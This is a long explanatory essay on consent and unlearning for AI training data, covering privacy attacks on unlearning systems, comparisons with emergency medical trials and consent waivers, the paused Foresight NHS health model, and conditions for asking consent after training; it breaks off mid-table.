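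Cohen and colleagues admit that publishing an exact median protects privacy poorly to begin with, so they also describe an attack on a figure that an organization could safely publish once if it added a little random noise. For example, a secret list might hold 500 numbers between 1 and 1,000, each belonging to a patient. The attacker uses fake accounts to add 3,000 copies of every number in that range. The system then counts how many times each number appears and publishes how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

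The figure starts at zero because every number occurs either 3,000 or 3,001 times. To find out whether 7 is on the secret list, the attacker asks the system to delete two copies of 7. If 7 is on the list, 2,999 copies remain, the remainder is 2 and the published figure rises to 1. Otherwise, 2,998 copies remain and the figure stays at zero. The attacker then deletes a third copy to reset the count and moves on to another number. If the system adds noise to each figure, the attacker can ask about large overlapping groups of numbers and combine the answers.

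This version needs an enormous number of fake entries. The researchers prove that, for another specially designed task, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset with very few, a number that can grow as slowly as one likes as the dataset grows. The attack works against any system that answers as if it had retrained perfectly after each deletion, so a faster or more exact unlearning method wouldn't stop it.

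Under a different proposed standard, someone who requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original result and the deleted entries already reveal. The clinic's total meets this standard because subtracting Alice's hours reveals nothing about anyone else, but it still exposes Alice.

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), a response to the earlier paper that shares three of its authors, protects both groups by requiring two guarantees. After a deletion, the answers must follow the same probabilities as if the entry had never existed. The whole series of published answers must also satisfy differential privacy, so that adding or removing one entry, or one deletion request, hardly changes what anyone could see.

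For totals, the system can achieve this by adding noise that doesn't depend on the data. It reuses some of the noise from one publication to the next to keep errors manageable. Over 1,024 publications, each total contains at most 11 pieces of noise. The clinic might publish 417 and then 396, and nobody could work out Alice's 12 hours from the difference. For totals, histograms and some kinds of clustering, a system that already satisfies differential privacy can also answer as if the deleted entry had never existed, with essentially no extra error. But when the task is to count the different values in a dataset, a system that gives both guarantees must make large errors even in easy cases where privacy alone would allow small ones.

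Neither paper tests language models, and Cohen and colleagues designed their tasks to make the attack work. An attacker would find it much harder to learn about Nora's neighbors from two versions of a chatbot. But the papers show that making a model behave as if it had never seen Nora's post is a different goal from keeping the post private. A developer that promises Nora privacy has to consider what people can learn by comparing versions.

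### Is it enough to leave people out of the next model?

A developer might reply that this effort is unnecessary. It can delete Nora's post from its dataset, train its next model without the post, and retire the current model when the new one is ready. This takes little extra work, because the developer was going to train a new model anyway. It avoids the damage that approximate unlearning can do, and compression or further training can't bring back what the new model never learned. If the post appeared only once and nobody can extract it, the current model also poses little risk in the meantime.

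The argument is strong if Nora objects mainly to influence and is willing to wait, but only if the developer
 keeps a record of her refusal and uses it to find her post again in every new crawl, since Common Crawl's archive still contains it. The developer also has to keep the old model's answers about her out of the new training data. Finally, it has to retire the old model, because a company that keeps selling it to some customers has only added a second model that respects her refusal. A developer that has published the old weights can't retire them.

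Waiting for the next model is not enough if the current one reveals her illness. She then needs a filter or approximate unlearning now, even if it's imperfect, and a new model trained without her data later. Leaving her data out of the next model also doesn't change what the developer earns from the current one.

In some emergency trials, researchers end a patient's participation when he refuses but keep the data they have already collected. A developer could cite this as a precedent for ending Nora's participation in training but keeping the model.

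However, the researchers and the developer have different reasons for keeping the data. Tom's researchers keep his results because removing them could hide a drug's harm from future patients. Removing one forum post would hardly change a language model, and the developer keeps Nora's influence because taking it out is expensive. The researchers also use Tom's file to answer a fixed question, while the developer offers the public a service built on its model and puts the model to new uses every day.

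The DUMAS stroke trial is a better precedent. When someone refuses, it keeps only an anonymized record of serious harms, which the trial needs for a specific reason, and erases the rest of that person's data. A developer following its example would delete the stored post at once, block any answers that reveal it, and give Nora a date by which it will retire the current model, so that she can tell a delay from a refusal to act.

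## Does the case for emergency trials carry over to AI training?

The investigator could enroll Tom without first asking him because Tom was unable to answer and the drug would soon be useless. A developer that trained on Nora's post without asking her needs an excuse that already applied in 2024.

AI developers don't have to follow the rules for emergency trials, but some of the reasons behind those rules may still apply to them. The table compares an emergency trial with training a commercial chatbot on text from the open web.

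| Condition | Emergency trial | Commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to answer | The patient can't consent, and there is no time to ask a representative | Nearly all living authors could answer, though many are hard to find |
| Urgency | The treatment soon stops working | The text stays available for years; the deadline is commercial |
| Benefit to the person | The treatment may help the patient | Authors can benefit as users, whether or not the model trained on their text |
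| Risk | Minimal in the EU; reasonable for the condition in the US | Probably small for one obscure post, larger for details that many pages repeat |
| Need for these people's data | Only patients with the condition can show whether the treatment works | The developer needs a lot of text, but rarely any particular person's |
| Independent review | An ethics committee approves the plan first | No outside body has to approve the plan |
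| Public consultation | US researchers must consult the community; the EU's emergency article has no such rule | Developers have no general duty to consult the public |
| Asking soon afterwards | EU researchers must ask; US researchers must tell the patient, who may leave | Developers may publish a notice or offer an opt-out |

### The case for starting without consent

A developer's best argument is that it can't ask everyone for consent. Suppose a web archive contains text by a billion people, and a clerk needs five minutes to find and contact each author. Contacting them all would take about 83 million hours, or a year's work for some 46,000 clerks. Automated emails would take much less work, but they would miss people who posted under a username or have changed their email address.

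Asking for consent also changes whose text ends up in the data. Suppose a million people have written about their health, 100,000 of them about depression. If 60% of those 100,000 agree to training and 90% of the others do, the share of accounts about depression falls from 10% to 6.9%. The model would learn less about an illness that many people already hesitate to discuss. Emergency trials have a similar problem when the results leave out patients who died before anyone could ask for their consent.

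The risk to each author may also be small. Nobody gives Nora an untested drug, and a post that appeared only once probably can't be extracted from the model. If the chatbot helps millions of people understand a diagnosis, the public gains a lot while each author gives up very little. EU law allows a similar exchange by letting researchers enroll Tom partly to benefit future patients.

### Why the comparison with emergencies fails

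No amount of effort would have let Tom answer on Monday, whereas Nora could have answered on any day between 2015 and 2024 if the developer had spent the time and money to find her. The developer could often have made this easier by asking the forum's operator to email the members. This wouldn't work for a forum that closed years ago, so some authors really can't be reached.

Emergency rules apply to each patient separately. If a patient's wife is in the corridor and there is time, the investigator has to ask her, even if the next patient has no relatives. Under the same rule, a developer that can't reach the people who posted on a defunct forum would still have to ask the people it can reach. The size of the project doesn't remove that duty, just as a hospital can't skip consent in an ordinary trial by enrolling more patients than it has time to talk to.

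Researchers can test a treatment for bleeding only on people who are bleeding, but an AI developer can start with licensed books, out-of-copyright works and text from volunteers, and then measure what is still missing. A language model does need an enormous amount of text, while a trial works with a few thousand patients, but needing a lot of text doesn't by itself justify using people's text without consent. The objection that asking for consent skews the data is also weaker for a chatbot than for a medical study, because the web already overrepresents people who like to write online and developers filter it heavily to get the mixture they want.

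The argument from urgency more clearly fails to carry over to AI training. Tranexamic acid has to be given quickly because it may do harm three hours after an injury, but a forum post from 2015 is as useful for training in 2025 as it was in 2024. Meta paused because of regulators' questions and trained on European posts about 11 months later. It may have lost ground to its competitors by waiting, but it could still train.

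Delaying a useful technology may also cause deaths, as Roberts and colleagues argued about emergency drugs. If chatbots help doctors catch diseases earlier, every month of delay will harm some patients. This deserves weight when a developer can name the benefit and show that asking for consent would postpone it. However, most of the work needn't wait for people's answers, because a developer can contact them while it builds its data center and trains on text it already has permission to use.

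The benefit to the person is also different. Tom can get the trial drug only by being in the trial, whereas Nora can use the chatbot and get practically the same answers even if the developer leaves out her post. She does benefit from other people's text, so fairness may give her a reason to contribute her own. But people usually decide for themselves whether to return a favor they didn't ask for.

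A small risk to each person can still harm many people. If training on a billion people's data seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, for example by revealing an illness to an employer, it would harm 10,000 people. The CRASH-2 emergency trial enrolled about 20,000 patients in total. An ethics committee that looked only at the risk to each person would miss the total harm, so a developer should estimate both.

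Nobody outside the company has to check such an estimate before training starts. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, but the company writes the assessment itself and has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk would remain. An investigator running an emergency trial, like the company, has an interest in going ahead, because the trial needs patients, so the emergency rules leave approval to an ethics committee.

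Consulting the public is easier than asking every author, and it is feasible however many authors there are. NHS England, which runs England's health service, held 18 hours of discussions over five workshops about when patients should be able to opt out of data use. A developer could pay for something similar. The participants couldn't consent for Nora, but they could tell the developer that a kidney forum feels private to its members even though anyone can read it.

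The emergency conditions apply together, so a developer can't make up for failing one by doing well on the others. Researchers may act before asking because patients can't answer and treatment is urgent, and training a commercial chatbot meets neither condition.

### The waiver for research on existing records

Most medical researchers who use data without consent do so outside emergencies. Someone studying ten years of hospital records may face the same difficulties as an AI developer, because the patients have moved or died and there are too many to ask. Ethics boards can waive consent for such studies, so the waiver is a closer comparison to AI training than the emergency trial is.

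In the United States, the conditions are in the Common Rule, the federal regulations for research on people that most federal departments conduct or fund. A board may waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine checkup;
- researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably carry out the research without it in that form;
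- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- researchers will give people relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The rule requires neither urgency nor a benefit to the people in the records. It could therefore suit a project like *TWICE* (2026), a model that forecasts what will happen to intensive care patients and simulates how they would respond to treatment. Its developers used records from Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group.

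Under the second condition, researchers have to show that they couldn't practicably do the study without a waiver. It isn't enough that asking these particular people for consent would be difficult. If the researchers could answer the same question with records from patients who have agreed, they don't need a waiver.

A waiver also can't always override a refusal. The Common Rule lets researchers ask people for broad consent, which covers storing identifiable information and using it in studies that nobody has planned yet. If someone refuses, a review board can't later waive consent for that storage or use.

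Nora's developer would rarely have to meet these conditions, because it funds its own work and a post that anyone can read may not count as private information under the rule. The conditions are still a good test of whether the developer acted reasonably, because they address the problem it says it had.

Most obscure posts plausibly meet the risk condition. Practicability depends on what the developer could have built from text it had permission to use, and the developer would have to provide evidence of that. The condition about identifiable information is the hardest to meet, because a chatbot can learn from Nora's account of dialysis without her name, town or email address. A board would probably reject training on the post as she wrote it. It might allow training on a version without those details, provided the developer removed them reliably and told people about the training.

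### A general justification

The Common Rule lists conditions without explaining why they are enough. Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016), in *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, offer a general justification. They argue that research without consent is permissible in either of two situations:

- obtaining consent is impracticable, and the research infringes no right of the participants;
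- obtaining consent is impracticable, and the research infringes a right, but the infringement is minor and the expected social value outweighs it.

The first situation could cover a study that counts how often words appear in old newspapers. It would cover Nora's developer only if she has no right to decide who trains on her post. Someone could argue that she has no such right because training is like reading, which needs no permission once she has published the post. Unlike a reader, the developer copies the post, processes it and builds a product on the result, and EU data protection law gives Nora rights over some of those steps. The post also concerns her health, so it would be hard to show that no right is involved.

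In the second situation, the developer can admit that it infringed a right and argue that the infringement was minor. That argument is reasonable when the data is one post that nobody can extract from the model, but much weaker when the chatbot repeats a person's address or illness to strangers.

The benefit is harder to measure. A chatbot may have great social value, but no single post, including Nora's, accounts for most of it. A fair test would compare a model trained on everything with one trained only on text that the developer could use with permission. The developer has a serious argument for using the rest if the second model is much worse. If it is nearly as good, the extra text adds little value, however popular the chatbot is.

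Profit doesn't rule out this justification, since drug companies also profit from research that helps patients. But research usually produces findings that others can check and use, while a commercial developer may keep private its model's weights and much of what it has learned. The public then benefits mainly from the product, on terms the company sets.

Gelinas and colleagues allow a minor infringement of people's rights when the social value of the research outweighs it. The Common Rule, read literally, might not, because its fourth condition protects those rights without mentioning social value. Gelinas and colleagues are more candid that researchers infringe a patient's rights when they open her file without asking. Their approach also depends heavily on who weighs the infringement against the social value. An ethics board has no stake in the result, but a developer that weighs Nora's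 rights against the value of its own product has a strong incentive to find the infringement minor.

Applied Clinical Trials describes a different proposal, for health systems that learn continuously from the care they give. Research could go ahead without individual consent if it has no negative effect on outcomes or values that matter to patients. The public would be notified, and patients would sit in significant numbers on the committees that approve the research. This would at least prevent the people who want the data from deciding alone.

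### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

A public health model should have a better chance of meeting these conditions. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained one such model, Foresight, on English health records. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to auto-complete for medical timelines. The model learns from sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, and predicts the next event.

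The records cover about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. If Nora had been a patient in England, the records would probably have included her dialysis. Nobody asked the patients individually. NHS England had removed direct identifiers, and the researchers worked inside its Secure Data Environment, a protected computer system that neither the records nor the model may leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

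These safeguards reduce the risk considerably. Nobody can download the weights, so there are no uncontrolled copies. But the records are still personal data. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a medical privacy campaign group, gives the example of a woman with three or more children. Her record keeps the dates of the births, and almost certainly no other record has the same combination. Anyone who knows those dates could find her record and read the rest of her history. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also warned that the richness that makes such data valuable makes it very hard to anonymize, and wanted these models to stay under strict NHS control.

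NHS England defends using everybody's records on the grounds that small datasets often overlook minorities and people with rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about four times among 400,000 patients, too few for a model to learn much from, but about 570 times among 57 million.

For more common diseases, the need is less obvious. Delphi-2M, a similar model, was trained on data from 400,000 UK Biobank participants, who had volunteered for health research. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), it predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and researchers validated it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting its weights. The first version of Foresight used the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to the team's slides in *UK AI 2025* (2025). The team could therefore test how much the other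 records add, and for which patients. The results would be better evidence of necessity than the general point that more data helps.

### What went wrong with Foresight

The dispute was mostly about the project's purpose and approval. Much of the data came from family doctors (GPs). The government legally required every GP practice in England to share patient data for the COVID-19 response. Minutes by IGARD (2020), the group that then advised on releasing NHS data, describe a collection "for the duration of the COVID-19 emergency period".

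In May 2025 the universities announced that they were training Foresight. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that they hadn't known about this use of the data. RCGP (2025) said that GPs, as controllers of their patients' data, wanted to be sure nobody used it beyond its scope. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the two bodies asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England defended its controls but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

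medConfidential accuses the team of using the pandemic as an excuse and of stressing the COVID limit only after the protests. The second charge goes too far, since Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported the limit on May 8, a day after King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) appeared. Still, NHS England's case study lists uses beyond COVID research among the next steps. The team evidently hoped that a model built on emergency data would have a longer career.

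Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* that emergency shortcuts tend to become long-term practice, and that organizations should check permission again each time they reuse crisis data. Their point also applies to the comparison with emergency trials. A pandemic may excuse collecting records quickly in 2020, but it doesn't explain why a project that began in 2023 had no time for the ordinary review.

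The most damaging question for Foresight is whether that review took place. In its case study, NHS England mentions "rigorous approval processes" and members of the public who helped approve and shape the research. medConfidential searched the minutes of the two groups that normally advise on GP data and found no discussion of the model. According to the complaint, a board at Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that arranged the researchers' access, had approved it. In June 2025, NHS England's independent advisory group considered HDR UK's wider COVID program, for which AGD (2025) lists 16 universities as controllers. medConfidential writes that the group didn't support most of the pending projects that HDR UK had already approved.

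Patients also had limited means of refusing. The pandemic collection left out people who had told their GP practice not to share their records. Because of a pandemic exception, it didn't apply the National Data Opt-out, the better-known way for English patients to refuse the use of their data for research and planning. medConfidential accepts that exception for real COVID work. If Foresight had another purpose, the difficulty of asking patients can't justify using the data of people who had opted out, because they had already refused.

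The project was still on hold in 2026. That August, team members published a preprint, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes at length. Before the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had run first tests on COVID-related predictions. They had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what the enthusiastic statements at the launch were based on, and reports that the team has not submitted the project for approval since.

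medConfidential also gives an account of the regulator's findings. It writes that the ICO treated NHS England as the controller instead of HDR UK and accepted that Foresight was a COVID project, but found that the team hadn't followed NHS England's rules. The group is a determined opponent of the project, and the investigation report doesn't appear to be public. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

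The government has meanwhile chosen a stricter rule for other research with the same GP data. Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reports that doctors' representatives feared a loss of trust if researchers could reuse the data without asking patients, and that the health department promised to share it only where a patient had given explicit consent. A notice by NHS England (2026) confirms that approved studies can now receive their own participants' records on that condition. This works for a study whose volunteers have already signed a form, but it wouldn't give Foresight the whole population's records.

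### Would Foresight qualify for a waiver?

The Common Rule doesn't apply in England, but Foresight would meet more of its conditions than a chatbot would. The risk is low as long as the model stays where it is. Collecting individual consent from 57 million people would be slow and would leave gaps, probably among the patients doctors already reach least. The team also worked without names and addresses.

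However, the NHS can contact its patients, unlike a developer that has only a username from 2015. It could have announced the project beforehand and let people refuse. The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data in England, notes that people generally support using data for public benefit but are often unaware that it happens, and can be surprised even by uses they find acceptable. Telling patients first would have taken little effort and addressed the doctors' main complaint.

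On the account by Gelinas and colleagues, whether the training was justified depends heavily on its purpose. If Foresight was COVID research, the infringement of patients' rights was probably minor, and the benefit of helping the health service plan for the aftereffects of a pandemic could outweigh it. If it was a general model, the team also broke the terms on which GPs had shared the records, which is more serious than using data that came with no promise. The lack of results doesn't show whether the training was justified, because that depends on the value researchers could expect at the start. But an independent committee should have judged that expectation before the training, and apparently none did.

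### Which training comes nearest?

A health model comes nearest to meeting the conditions if an independent board approves it, the developer has shown that smaller or consented datasets won't do, patients who have refused are left out, and the model stays in a secure environment. Foresight had the secure environment and a plausible need for data on rare diseases, so the team and NHS England could have avoided its main faults. Models of intensive care fit particularly well, because many of the patients couldn't have given or refused consent when the hospital recorded their data, though most survivors could later.

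The next closest parallel to emergency trials is noncommercial research on old public text, if researchers remove names and contact details and cannot reach the people who wrote it. The developer of a commercial chatbot trained on the same text can similarly argue that getting consent is impracticable, but the project usually lacks independent review, and the developer decides for itself whether the benefit is worth the intrusion.

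A platform that trains AI on its own users' posts is furthest from meeting the conditions for emergency trials. It already sends those users notices, so it can't claim that asking for their consent is impracticable.

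## What would make consent after training meaningful?

Suppose Nora's developer decides to ask her properly for consent. The developer can't undo the 2024 training, but it could still let her decide about the current model and the next one. Whether that choice is meaningful depends on what she can know about the model and what the developer will do if she refuses.

### Can anyone know what they are agreeing to?

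*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that consent to AI training fails even when the developer asks first. Both authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They call their first objection the scope problem. A voice actor might let a developer train a speech model on her recordings so that it can narrate audiobooks. Someone could later use the model to produce political endorsements or hate speech in her voice. Nobody can list every possible output in advance, so she can't be fully informed when she agrees.

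Their second objection, the temporality problem, is that she can't effectively withdraw. The recordings keep influencing the weights unless the developer retrains the model. Developers also keep fine-tuning their models, and one model's output can end up in the next model's training data. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree to the use of their data may help build systems that later narrow their choices. For example, a bank could train a model on its customers' financial histories and then use it to refuse some of them loans.

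If consent required people to foresee every result, the scope problem would rule out too much consent. Someone who lends a friend her car can't list the trips he will make, but she can tell him not to take it abroad. Likewise, the actor needs enforceable limits more than a forecast of every sentence her cloned voice will speak. Limits are harder to set for a chatbot, which people use for almost anything. However, few of a chatbot's answers have anything to do with Nora, whereas everything a cloned voice says seems to come from the actor. Nora mainly needs to know whether the chatbot reveals anything about her and what kind of product her post helps to build.

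Pistilli and Trevelin also mention the philosopher Catherine Flick's less demanding view that informed consent is a "waiver of normative expectations". Members of a kidney forum normally expect that nobody will build a product from their posts. By consenting, Nora would set that expectation aside for a stated purpose. She would have to understand the expectation and the purpose, which is much easier than understanding a neural network.

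Asking for consent after training lets the developer give Nora better information. In 2024 it could only predict how its model would behave, but by 2026 it can test the model and show her the results. For example, it could ask the model about her in 1,000 different ways. If no answer reveals her illness, the true rate of disclosure for questions of that kind is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of getting 1,000 answers without a disclosure would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The developer can also tell her who uses the model, for what, and what has gone wrong so far.

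But Nora gets this information when she has fewer options. If she had refused in 2024, the developer could easily have left out her post. Test results also apply to only one version of a model, and further training can change what the model reveals. A developer could combine the advantages of early and late requests by asking before training and again, with test results, before release. If it didn't ask before training, its later request should cover a named version and stated uses, and Nora's permission should lapse when either changes.

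Javed and colleagues propose something similar for crisis data. Each record carries a tag with the permitted purposes and a time limit, and software checks the tag before every training run or search. They write that this could reduce the risk of misuse by up to 40%, but report no experiment to support the figure.

The temporality problem is the more serious of the two, since good information is of little use to someone whose refusal changes nothing.

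### Seven conditions for a late request

Ordinary consent requires information, a free choice and an expression of will. A late request needs further safeguards, because the developer already has what it wants and may gain from every month of delay. Together, these requirements suggest seven conditions:

- The developer tells each person individually which data it used and in which models.
- It asks promptly.
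- It limits its use of the model until it has an answer.
- It counts only an affirmative answer as consent.
- It doesn't penalize anyone for refusing.
- It states in advance what a refusal will change, in a form that someone can check.
- An independent body oversees the process.

### Individual notice

Denmark's data protection authority has ruled on how to inform people in a case about student grants. Rijo (2026) reports in *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI trained on 3,000 student aid* that a government agency planned to train an AI system on about 3,000 old applications for a disability supplement. The system would check whether new applicants had sent enough paperwork. The old applications included names, identity numbers and health information.

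In June 2024 the authority advised that existing law allowed the agency to develop the system, but that a notice on its website wouldn't be enough. The agency had to inform the applicants, whom the authority described as "a vulnerable target group", by post or digital mail.

The agency had not yet trained the system, and it had to inform the applicants but did not need their consent. Still, if a website notice is not enough to inform people whose addresses an agency has, it is also not enough to ask for their permission.

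Nora's developer should send her a copy of the post, name the models it trained on the post and list anyone else who received the data or the weights. Examples of the chatbot's answers would help too. Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, worked on a project with the insurer Tryg, which wanted to test an AI document assistant on old claims. The authority warned that people may find it hard to understand what such use of their data involves.

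Tracing the data is the main cost. A developer needs records of which datasets and models it used each text in. If it didn't keep these records, reconstructing them will be expensive, but it also needs them to honor a refusal.

The EDPB describes an exception that can excuse a developer from informing people one by one when doing so would take disproportionate effort, as developers may argue it would for everyone on the web. But a developer shouldn't count people it hasn't contacted as having consented, so it needs a different justification for using their data.

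### Asking promptly and waiting for the answer

The best time for a late request is after the developer has tested the model and before customers depend on it. The developer can then explain the risks, and it loses less if someone refuses than it would after release. Waiting also makes people harder to reach, because contact details go out of date. If 5% of email addresses stop working each year, only about 57% still work after 11 years, the time between Nora's post and the letter.

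A developer should not benefit from taking longer to ask for consent, so it should hold back an unreleased model until the deadline for replies. If the model is already in use, the developer can at least avoid building new products on it, publishing its weights or training on the same data again before that deadline.

A deadline for replies, say 60 days with one reminder, would largely resolve a developer's fair objection that one unanswered letter shouldn't suspend a service that millions of people use. After the deadline, the developer treats silence as no consent and either removes the data or openly relies on another justification. An independent body could also let an existing service continue in the meantime if stopping it would harm people.

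Texas officials turned down a chance to wait and ask parents for consent. The state health department had stored dried blood spots left over from newborn disease screening, and several parents sued because it had never asked their permission. The Texas Tribune's *DSHS Will Destroy Blood Spots* (2009) reports that the department agreed to destroy all samples taken before May 27, 2009, and said the settlement would let it continue the screening program. Fox News' *Texas Health Authorities to Destroy Baby Blood Taken Without Consent* reports that the department also had to publish a list of the research projects that had used the samples.

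Privacy advocates then proposed keeping the samples while the state asked parents for electronic consent. Some key lawmakers supported the plan, and the plaintiffs pledged to void the settlement. The Texas Tribune's *DSHS Wouldn't Sign On to Blood Spot Accord* (2010) reports that the department declined and destroyed more than 5 million samples.

Other states also destroyed samples or agreed to. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Lawsuit settlement allows newborn screening program to move forward* (2014) announced the destruction of about 1.1 million blood spots and test results after a state Supreme Court ruling. The Minnesota Daily's *State juggles privacy and research* reports that this halted research throughout the state. ISNS's *Michigan to destroy leftover blood samples it took from newborns* reports that Michigan agreed to destroy more than 3 million spots in a partial settlement.

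Destroying everything protects parents who would refuse, but it also overrides those who would agree. If 90% of the Texas parents would have said yes, the state destroyed 4.5 million samples that it could have kept with permission. It could have separated the two groups because each child's blood was on its own card. A developer can likewise separate the records in its dataset by consent, but not the weights of a finished model.

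### Refusals that cost nothing and change something

Silence after an opt-out notice is hard to interpret, so a developer can only know that someone agrees if they say yes. Requiring a yes means fewer people will count as consenting than under an opt-out. If the developer believes most people who stay silent don't mind, it can make replying easier or send a reminder.

The person also has to be free to refuse. Nora should keep her chatbot account, at the same price and with the same features, whatever she answers. If the developer offers compensation for the 2024 training, people who refuse further use should get it too, because it pays for what the developer has already taken and because Nora would otherwise lose money by saying no. The developer can reasonably limit a fee for future use to the people who allow that use.

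The developer also needs to say what it will do if someone refuses. It might promise Nora that it will delete her post from its dataset within a week, leave it out of all later training and withdraw the current model by a given date. Javed and colleagues similarly distinguish what an organization can do at once, such as blocking further training on a record, from slower work such as retraining.

Because unlearning has limits, a developer may be able to offer Nora only an output filter for the current model. If so, it should tell her and ask for her consent only to future training, where it can act on her answer. Giving a refusal a real effect on the current model could be very expensive for the developer of a large chatbot, but asking before training can avoid much of that expense.

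### Who checks the developer's account?

When a developer asks for consent after training, it describes its own conduct, counts the replies and benefits from every yes. The Texas parents had a similar problem because they settled their lawsuit before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Two months later, the Texas Tribune's *DSHS Turned Over Hundreds of DNA Samples to Feds* (2010) revealed that the health department had given hundreds of the blood spots to a military laboratory, which was building a DNA database to help identify missing persons and solve old crimes. The parents had not seen the records of this transfer when they settled.

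An independent body with access to a developer's files could find such transfers before anyone answers the letter. It could also approve the wording, check the count and confirm that the developer keeps its promises. Developers may object that this would expose trade secrets and slow them down. Reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements, and an agreement about the cells of Henrietta Lacks suggests that review can be quick.

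In 1951 doctors took cells from the tumor of Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient, without her knowledge or consent. Laboratories around the world have used the resulting cell line, called HeLa, ever since. In 2013 researchers published the cells' genome without asking her family, then apologized and took the data offline. According to The New York Times (2013), two senior officials of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, traveled to Baltimore three times to meet the family. Lacks's granddaughter said the family worried most about what the genome would reveal about Lacks's children and grandchildren.

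Under their agreement, researchers must apply for access to the data and report each year on their work. A working group that includes two family members reviews the applications. *NIH and family of Henrietta Lacks reach agreement on access to HeLa* (McCarthy, 2013) adds that the NIH expects researchers it funds to put any full HeLa genome they produce into the same database. Slides by NHGRI (2013), the NIH's genome institute, show that the first application arrived on August 19 and that the group was due to send its recommendations on September 16.

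The NIH's agreement with Henrietta Lacks's family gives them continuing influence over new uses, which a single signature would not. It also doesn't hide the original lack of consent, since the NIH's publication guidance suggests an acknowledgment that the cell line came from Lacks's tumor cells "without her knowledge or consent".

Henrietta Lacks's family has only two seats on the advisory group set up under its agreement with the National Institutes of Health. The agreement covers genome data but not the cells themselves, so laboratories can go on growing them. Researchers with other funders were asked, but not required, to follow the same rules. An AI developer could set up a similar group to review new uses of a model, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

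### Bargaining as a group

If every developer wrote to Nora about every model, she might start agreeing just to clear her inbox. Pistilli and Trevelin call this problem consent fatigue. An organization acting for many people could read the requests, reject bad ones and hire experts to check developers' statements. It would also have more bargaining power, because a developer may care about losing a whole archive on kidney disease but hardly notices the loss of one forum post.

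Pistilli and Trevelin's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (Hugging Face, 2025) suggests collective bargaining, community governance and data fiduciaries, which are intermediaries with a legal duty to act in people's best interests. As an example of bargaining, it cites agreements between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ. Actors can opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin think it is still unclear how well the agreements protect them.

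The union negotiates minimum terms and each actor decides whether to accept them, which is a sensible division of work. An organization for forum members could do the same, and it could refuse to recommend any deal without an audit. But it couldn't consent for Nora if she disagreed, no matter how many other members voted yes.

Javed and colleagues would let a "delegated community channel" give permission. This can work if each person has chosen the organization, knows what it may decide and can leave. Union members have at least joined a union, but people whose posts happen to be in the same web archive haven't chosen anyone to represent them. Running a forum doesn't make its operator their representative.

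Collective refusals have limits too. If most members of the kidney forum vote against training, a member who wants to contribute should still be able to offer her own posts. She would have to leave out other members' replies and anything that identifies them.

### The dead, children and people nobody can find

If Nora had died in 2025, nobody could give her consent in 2026, though data protection law might still cover her post in some countries. Denmark's Data Protection Act (reproduced by Danske Love) applies for ten years after a person's death. Such a rule protects the data but doesn't authorize anyone to consent on the dead person's behalf.

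After Nora's death, her relatives can report what she wanted, and a developer should respect a refusal she made while alive. Her relatives can also speak for themselves, as the Lacks family did. If Nora's kidney disease is hereditary, her post reveals something about her sister's health, so her sister has her own reason to object.

A parent has to give or refuse consent for a young child, but parents don't have unlimited authority over their children's data. In November 2026, Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, criticized two influencers for sharing pictures and videos of their children without a lawful basis (*To influencere skal fjerne indhold med deres børn (influencer 1)*, 2026). The influencers must remove the material from their public profiles. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that it may train on a child's photograph just because a parent posted it.

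When a parent agrees, the developer should ask the child for consent at 18, or earlier if the child can understand the question. To do this, it has to keep a date of birth and a working address for years, which creates another privacy risk. If it doesn't want to keep those records, it can leave children's data out.

Tracking down the people whose data was used can also be intrusive. To contact someone who posted about depression under a username, a developer might have to find out the real name she deliberately withheld. The developer should instead use the contact details it already has, publish a notice and let people come forward, without counting those who never do as having consented.

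### A hospital with 10,000 records

A hypothetical hospital has trained a model on the records of 10,000 patients without asking them. The model predicts which patients are likely to return as emergencies within a month. The hospital now wants their consent to keep using the model and to train later versions.

1. The hospital lists every copy of the model and stops sharing it or training on the records. The ethics committee lets two wards keep using it for three months because doctors there rely on it.
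2. The hospital finds that 500 of the patients have died. It writes to the other 9,500, addressing the letters for 1,000 children to their parents. It explains which parts of the record it used, what the model does and what will happen after a yes, a no or no reply. It promises that nobody's care will depend on the answer.
3. The post office returns 500 letters. Of the 9,000 people reached, 4,500 reply. The hospital sends the others one reminder, and 900 of them answer.
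4. Of these 5,400 people, 90% agree.

| Group | Patients | What the hospital does with the records |
|---|---|---|
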